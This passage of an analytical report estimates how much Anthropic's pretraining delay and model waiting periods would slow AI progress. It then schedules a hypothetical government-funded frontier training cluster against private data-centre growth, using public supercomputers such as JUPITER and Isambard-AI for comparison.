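A simpler calculation shows how six weeks can shrink to two or three days. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers keep working with their best existing model. They lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If the new model makes research *m* times as fast, having it 42 days late delays later progress by:

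42 × (1 − 1/*m*)

If a new model speeds up research by 6%, *m* is 1.06 and the delay is 2.4 days. With a 50% speedup, the delay is 14 days. An estimate of two to three days therefore corresponds to a new model that makes research only about 5 to 8% faster than the old one does. The assumed speedup is the assumption that matters most, though this derivation is not the AI Futures Project's own.

The same group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, because it would apply to every new frontier model rather than to a single run. The last column below comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the AI Futures Project's model.

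| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

These figures assume that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid AI progress, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The total delay is also shorter than the sum of the waits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and assumes six more generations of Claude, for which the full waits would total 84 days. Gould and Bostock get 37 days because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

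The estimate for the pretraining delay is probably too low. Lifland says so himself, though he thinks the error is small. But if some dangerous capabilities appear only after a very large run, smaller experiments couldn't replace the postponed one, and the delay would be close to the full six weeks. Amodei's statement that Anthropic can recover "far from all" of the lost time also suggests a delay of more than a few days, although he may have meant when the next model is finished rather than when dangerous capabilities arrive.

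The transfer of more than 100 employees could also add to the delay. An estimate that covers only the postponed run would leave out that effect, and it would also be too low if Anthropic extended the delay beyond January.

Other errors could make the estimate too high. Anthropic may use the freed chips for experiments that make the January run more efficient. Another company may also reach the same capabilities first, in which case Anthropic's delay would not change when they first appear.

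The underlying model also missed a major recent development. Less than three months before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that progress would speed up by a factor of 1.7 by November. Results can also change a lot with one assumption. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a related model in which AI improves only slowly at judging whether research has real value. That model predicts that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks in February 2029. With the much faster improvement that the AI Futures Project assumes, the predicted date is June 2027.

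The AI Futures Project also takes a side in this debate, as it wants AI research paused as soon as possible. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Unlike Anthropic's delay, such a cap would also slow smaller experiments.

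## Scheduling a public or multinational project against the private record

Suppose one or more governments approve and fund a project to train a frontier model on January 1, 2027. If the project can rent a working cluster almost at once, it could release the model in August 2027. If it builds on open land and has to wait for grid power, the release could slip to 2033.

### Three routes to a trained model

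The example project needs 110,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the same number of accelerators as the first cluster at Colossus 2. That cluster has 239 MW of IT power and cost about $9.1 billion, according to Epoch AI.

A pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations on that many chips, at 25% utilization, takes 84 days before interruptions. It takes about 3.5 months if the cluster spends 80% of its time on useful training, and a little over 6 months under the pessimistic assumption of 44%. Post-training and testing add six weeks to seven months, based on Grok 3 and GPT-4 respectively. The release therefore comes 5 to 13 months after the cluster enters service.

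A public body usually has to hold a competition before it signs a large contract. The length of this stage varied widely between two European supercomputers. Buying Isambard-AI in Britain took about a month, from the government's award in mid-September 2023 to the contract with the manufacturer, HPE, in mid-October (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, *Isambard-AI*, 2024). Procurement for JUPITER in Germany took eight and a half months, from January 16 to October 3, 2023 (Lippert, Michielsen and colleagues, *JUPITER*, 2025). The low schedules below allow one month for purchasing, and the high ones allow nine.

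| Route | Case | Critical path to a working cluster, in months | Cluster in service | Model released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a cluster | Low | Purchasing 1 + setup 1 = 2 | March 2027 | August 2027 |
| Rent a cluster | High | Purchasing 9 + chips 6 + installation 3 = 18 | July 2028 | August 2029 |
| Convert a building, with on-site power | Low | Purchasing 1 + chips 6 + installation 3 = 10 | November 2027 | April 2028 |
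| Convert a building, with on-site power | High | Purchasing 9 + permits 13 + power plant 15 + installation 3 = 40 | May 2030 | June 2031 |
| Build on open land, with a grid connection | Low | Purchasing 1 + construction and installation 16 = 17 | June 2028 | November 2028 |
| Build on open land, with a grid connection | High | Purchasing 9 + grid connection 51 + installation 3 = 63 | April 2032 | May 2033 |

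These are plausible good and bad cases, not limits.

**Renting.** The low case assumes that a company has a large idle cluster to rent out, as SpaceX had when Anthropic was looking for one. The month for setup is a guess at how long it takes to move data and adapt software. The high case assumes that no running cluster is free, but a cloud company has a finished hall with power and orders chips for it. If the provider has no finished hall, the project has to wait for construction, and one of the other schedules applies.

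**Converting a building.** xAI had its first cluster at Colossus 2 running less than eight months after land clearing began. The example project can't quite match that, even if its builders are just as fast, because chips ordered at the end of month 1 arrive at the end of month 7 and installing them takes until month 10.

In the high case, power is on the critical path. Permits take about 13 months, and the project orders its power plant only after it has them. The plant then takes 15 months, roughly as long as Crusoe needed at Abilene from ordering turbines to finishing. Fitting out and testing the building takes almost as long, so a faster power plant would save very little time. Even this schedule could be optimistic. A year after its developers first applied for an air permit, Project Jupiter still had neither the permit nor a gas pipeline.

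**Building on open land.** Abilene and New Carlisle both took 16 months from land clearing to first operation. A newcomer could match that only if it starts with a site that already has permits and roughly 300 MW of available grid power. Construction would then determine the schedule, and the chips could slip by about seven months without delaying first operation.

The high case assumes 12 months for a grid study and agreement, 36 months for a transformer ordered afterwards, and 3 months to install it. Permits and conventional construction would be finished well over a year before electricity was available. In the crowded areas where a grid connection takes seven to ten years, waiting for one is too slow for an urgent project.

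### What a newcomer lacks

Private developers' fastest times depend on advantages that a public project would not have when it starts, some of which are easier to buy than others.

*Chip allocation* matters most when everything else goes well. xAI had racks in place at Colossus 2 about five months after work began because it already had an allocation from Nvidia. In the low conversion schedule, having chips on order before January 1 would save a project a month or two, after which construction would be the slowest step. In a shortage, a project without an early order could lose much more time. A government has good credit and can pay deposits, but it would still be asking Nvidia to put it ahead of customers who buy every quarter.

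Supplier relations matter more for electrical equipment. In the high open-land schedule, ordering the transformer on the day the project applies for a connection would cut 12 months from the critical path. Large developers with several sites can risk ordering the wrong transformer because they could use it at another site, but a public buyer with only one site would not have that option.

A government could hire an *experienced builder* such as Crusoe or Vantage instead of setting up its own construction organization, although it would compete with the builder's existing customers for crews. Inexperience can delay a project by months, as it probably did at Nebius's New Jersey site. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues say Isambard-AI in Bristol was built quickly partly because the same team was already installing another supercomputer, Isambard 3, at the same location.

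*Tolerance for legal risk* is the hardest advantage for a public body to copy. Utilities told xAI that power for its first cluster could take years, according to Cleanview, and the company turned to mobile gas turbines instead. It later ran turbines at Southaven without permits and now faces a lawsuit over them. A government that did this would be breaking rules it is supposed to enforce. A government that waits for permits can expect the usual delays. Cleanview reports that permitting problems have held up data centers with on-site power across the United States.

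A public project may have an advantage in land. The University of Bristol put Isambard-AI in a car park on a science park where it already had up to 5 MW of power. Planning permission there took eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the city center. A government that owns a closed factory or a retired power station with a working grid connection could skip some of the longest waits in the table, but the connection would need to be about 60 times larger than Bristol's.

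### How far the record could move

While the project is under way, private companies will keep building larger sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 set the current record of about 1.475 million H100-equivalents in late November 2026. That figure is almost exactly on the trend.

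A developer that sized its project to today's record and finished in 24 months would face a record larger by a factor of:

2^(24 ÷ 7) = 10.8

The record would then be about 16 million H100-equivalents. The record for IT power doubles every ten months, so over the same 24 months it would grow 2^(24 ÷ 10), or 5.3, times, to about 6.6 GW.

The seven-month doubling time equals growth of 3.3 times a year, but it is based on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI varied its estimates of capacity and dates to allow for errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, or about 5 to 26 times over two years.

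#### Checking the trend against real sites

Any site that will hold the record in 2028 is probably under construction already, so a forecast doesn't have to rely on the trend alone. Epoch AI's projections for individual sites grow much more slowly than the trend. The trend column below starts from 1.475 million on January 1, 2027.

| Date | Record if the trend holds | Largest site in Epoch AI's projections |
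|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | 1.8 million | Colossus 2, 1.8 million |
| November 2027 | 4.2 million | QTS Cedar Rapids, 2.3 million |
| May 2028 | 7.5 million | Fairwater Wisconsin, 4.5 million |
| December 2028 | 15.9 million | Project Jupiter, 5.1 million |

By the end of 2028, the largest site would have about 3.5 times today's record instead of 11 times. If Project Jupiter is late, which seems likely given its missing pipeline, Fairwater Wisconsin would probably be the largest site, at 3.1 times today's record. The gap is wider in power, since Fairwater's planned 2,263 MW is only 1.8 times Colossus 2's current IT power.

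In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the record to stall until the second half of 2027 and then return to the trend when QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana were complete. It has since lowered its projections for both sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that it cut Cedar Rapids from 3.67 million H100-equivalents to 2.25 million on October 30. In June it expected Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, but it now expects 2.8 million at the end of 2028 because the site has to wait for gas plants. The stall was shorter than Epoch AI expected, however, because Colossus 2 grew by about a third between the June and late November estimates.

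The projections could be too low for 2028 because they include only sites where construction has started. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to 946 MW in 15.5 months, so a company could begin a record-breaking site in mid-2027 and finish it by the end of 2028. SpaceX says it will build far more than that. But most known projects have fallen behind schedule, and Epoch AI considered it unlikely that the record would grow faster than the trend through 2028. Planners can reasonably assume that the record at the end of 2028 will be three to five times today's. A record 11 times today's is possible, but several companies would have to beat their current schedules.

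#### What this means for the example

The project's 110,000 chips are equivalent to about 278,000 H100s, or 19% of today's record. Based on the site projections, that share would fall to about 15% if the project rents in March 2027, 12% if it has a converted building running in November 2027, and 6% if it builds on open land and finishes in June 2028.

Buying the chips later would help, because newer chips provide more compute per megawatt. Epoch AI expects Project Jupiter to have newer chips than the first cluster at Colossus 2, and its projected capacity works out at about 2,900 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,160. If the open-land project installed hardware as efficient as Project Jupiter's in its 239 MW, it would have about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 15% of the record in June 2028 instead of 6%. A project that takes the slower route should therefore set its power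 capacity early and choose its chip model as late as the supplier allows. The low schedule has seven months of float, which leaves some room to wait, unless the building's cooling or racks suit only one generation of chips.

By the same arithmetic, slow purchasing makes the project smaller relative to the record. If the competition takes nine months instead of one month, the project's relative size falls by more than half at the trend rate, and by about a third at the slower rate in the site projections.

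### How long public AI computers have taken

Public machines used to be the largest. In January 2019, Summit, at the US Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had the highest power capacity of any AI supercomputer, at 13 MW, according to Epoch AI. Leading public machines have stayed close to that size, with JUPITER drawing 17 MW during its benchmark run in 2025. Private machines have grown much larger, and Colossus 2 now has almost 100 times Summit's capacity.

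JUPITER and Isambard-AI both have official dates for each stage:

| | JUPITER | Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | June 14, 2022 (choice of site) | September 13, 2023 (award) |
| Contract for the computer | October 3, 2023 | Mid-October 2023 |
| First operation | May 2025 (trial operation) | March 26, 2024 (168 chips) |
| Main system in place | May 2025 | July 2025 |
| Time before the contract | 15.5 months | 1 month |
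| Time from contract to main system | About 19 months | About 21 months |
| Accelerators | About 24,000 | 5,448 |

After the contract, the two projects took almost the same time, even though JUPITER is more than four times as large. Nearly all the difference in their total times came before the contract.

The parties signed JUPITER's hosting agreement on December 14, 2022 (European Commission, *Hosting agreement signed for Europe’s first exascale Supercomputer*, 2022), six months after the site was chosen. The tender took most of the following year. The project's timeline could start even earlier, because Jülich, the research center that hosts JUPITER, had submitted its bid four months before the site was chosen.

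The work after the contract also started later than planned. EuroHPC JU, the European body that owns the machine, said in *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed* (2023) that installation would start in early 2024. But the project did not finish buying the containers that house the computer until January 2024. The foundation was ready in April, the containers arrived in September, and technicians began installing the main system in January 2025. A buyer that ordered the containers and the computer together, and poured the foundation during the tender, could have saved several months at some financial risk.

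JUPITER began trial operation in May 2025, according to Schöne's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated*. EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025) reports that politicians inaugurated it on September 5. The system was then "almost complete", in Schöne's words, with a second part built around general-purpose processors still to come. Measuring build time to the inauguration would therefore add four months to the time it took to get the accelerators running, even though the machine was still unfinished on that date.

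Isambard-AI started much faster. According to McIntosh-Smith and colleagues, workers began preparing the ground in late November 2023, a modular data center arrived by truck on March 11, 2024, and 168 chips were running 15 days later. By their dates, first power came more than five months after the contract, although they give the time as under four months. It came about four months after work began on the site.

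Those 168 chips are only 3% of the system. In April 2024 the team expected the rest to be in production by the end of the year, but the system officially launched on July 17, 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*. The university counts "just under 24 months" from the first discussions in the summer of 2023. Users got access to the full system in August, according to the university's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, which says projects of this kind normally take three to five years from funding to deployment.

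Colossus 1 is a useful comparison because xAI began work at its factory on April 24, 2024, three weeks after JUPITER's foundation was ready. JUPITER's containers were arriving on September 1, the day before Musk announced 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, four times as many as JUPITER would have the following May. xAI had an existing building and chips from Tesla, but JUPITER had the advantage of being far smaller.

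The public builds are much smaller than the example project, which limits what we can learn from them. At 12,000 hours of on-site labor per megawatt, a 17 MW machine in a conventional hall needs about 200,000 hours, and a 239 MW machine needs 2.9 million. A research campus can often supply 5 or 17 MW without a new power plant or transmission line, so neither public project had to solve the power supply problem that dominates the high schedules above. The 19 to 21 months they took after the contract are therefore better evidence of how public buyers work than of how long those buyers would need to build a frontier cluster.

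Newer public plans are closer to the example in size. The European Union's planned AI gigafactories would each have around 100,000 advanced chips, and in October 2025 the US Energy Department announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The announced sizes don't show how long these systems will take to build, and sites this large will face the waits for chips and power that JUPITER and Isambard-AI mostly avoided.

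### Does a public project have to build as fast as a private one?

One view is that a public project can reach the frontier only if it builds as fast as private companies do. The growth in record cluster size supports this, because a project that always takes three years to build what its competitors build in one and a half will start each training run with a much smaller cluster than theirs, however much it spends on its first cluster.

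The opposing view is that the project doesn't need to build new capacity, because enough already exists. The five largest sites have about 4.85 million H100-equivalents in total, and the example project needs less than 6% of that. It could rent that share, requisition it or pool capacity with other governments.

**Renting** is the fastest option that doesn't depend on compulsion. At early 2026 prices of $10 to $13 billion per gigawatt per year, the cluster would cost roughly $2.5 to $4.5 billion a year, depending on whether those prices refer to IT power or facility power. One year would cost much less than the $9.1 billion needed to build, but three years could cost as much or more. The project would also depend on the owner for security and repairs, which may be unacceptable if the project wants to keep the model's weights away from private companies or another country.

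**Requisition.** A government could order an owner to hand over a working cluster. The physical handover would take no longer than renting, but the government would still need the owner's engineers to run the machines, and displaced customers might go to court. A milder option is to make suppliers fill the government's orders first, which the US Defense Production Act allows. The project would then get chips before other buyers, but making them would still take about six months.

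Most governments have little compute to requisition. All five of the largest sites are in the United States. DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia is one of the few foreign sites large enough for the example. In June, Epoch AI projected that it would reach about 490,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026. Requisition is therefore mostly a theoretical option for a multinational project without the United States, and even renting may need American approval.

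Combining existing public machines would be too slow. JUPITER and Isambard-AI together have about 29,400 accelerators, each roughly equal to one H100. At 25% utilization, they would need about 26 months for the 10²⁷-operation run, even if they worked together perfectly and had no other users. Governments could instead pool their money to rent private capacity at several sites. Training one model across separate campuses is still uncommon, and developers have demonstrated it only on clusters smaller than the largest, according to Epoch AI. It would be safer to pretrain at a single large site and use smaller ones for reinforcement learning.

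For a project that wants one frontier model as soon as possible, renting is clearly better than trying to match xAI's construction speed. In the low schedules, the rental route releases a model in August 2027, three months before the conversion route has a working cluster. Building becomes more attractive if the governments want a series of models or need full control of the hardware. Construction speed then matters again, because each new site will compete with a larger record.

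The project could also combine the two approaches. On January 1, 2027, it could start looking for a cluster to rent and start securing a site, a grid connection and transformers. Its staff would learn to run large training jobs on the rented cluster, and the first model could be finished well before the new building. Combining the approaches would cost more than either alone, and the project would lose some of its equipment deposits if the governments later canceled the site.

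The main risk is that no owner agrees to rent out a cluster. The project should set a deadline, perhaps the end of June 2027, for signing a contract for one that is already running. If it misses the deadline, it should spend the money on converting a building instead. An early start on permits and power equipment would already have cut six months from the conversion.
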